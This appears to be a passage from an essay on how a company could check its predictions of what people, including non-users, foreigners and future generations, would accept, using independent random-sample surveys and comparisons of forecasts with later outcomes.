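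The best way for the company to check its predictions about non-users and foreigners is to record what it expects them to say, then have somebody else survey a random sample and publish both. A sample of 100 would usually estimate a true share of 80% to within about 8 percentage points, but it is less reliable at finding rare objections. If one person in a hundred has an objection nobody else has thought of, a sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including such a person, and it takes about 300 people to raise the chance to 95%. The survey could still miss the objection unless it includes an open question and somebody reads the answers.

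One reason for the company to imagine what people would accept, even if it also plans to ask them, is that it can't ask everyone about every rule. By checking its past predictions against people's answers, it could learn which kinds of prediction it can trust. If its guesses about Kenyans were usually right on tone but usually wrong on privacy, it would know to spend its interview money on privacy.

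No one can yet check a prediction about what people born in 2100 will accept. The closest substitute is to test predictions about nearer years. The company could write down in 2026 what it expects people to accept in 2028, 2031 and 2036, then compare each prediction with what people actually accept. If its typical error grew from 5 points after two years to 20 after ten, it would have good reason not to claim to know what people will accept in 2100.
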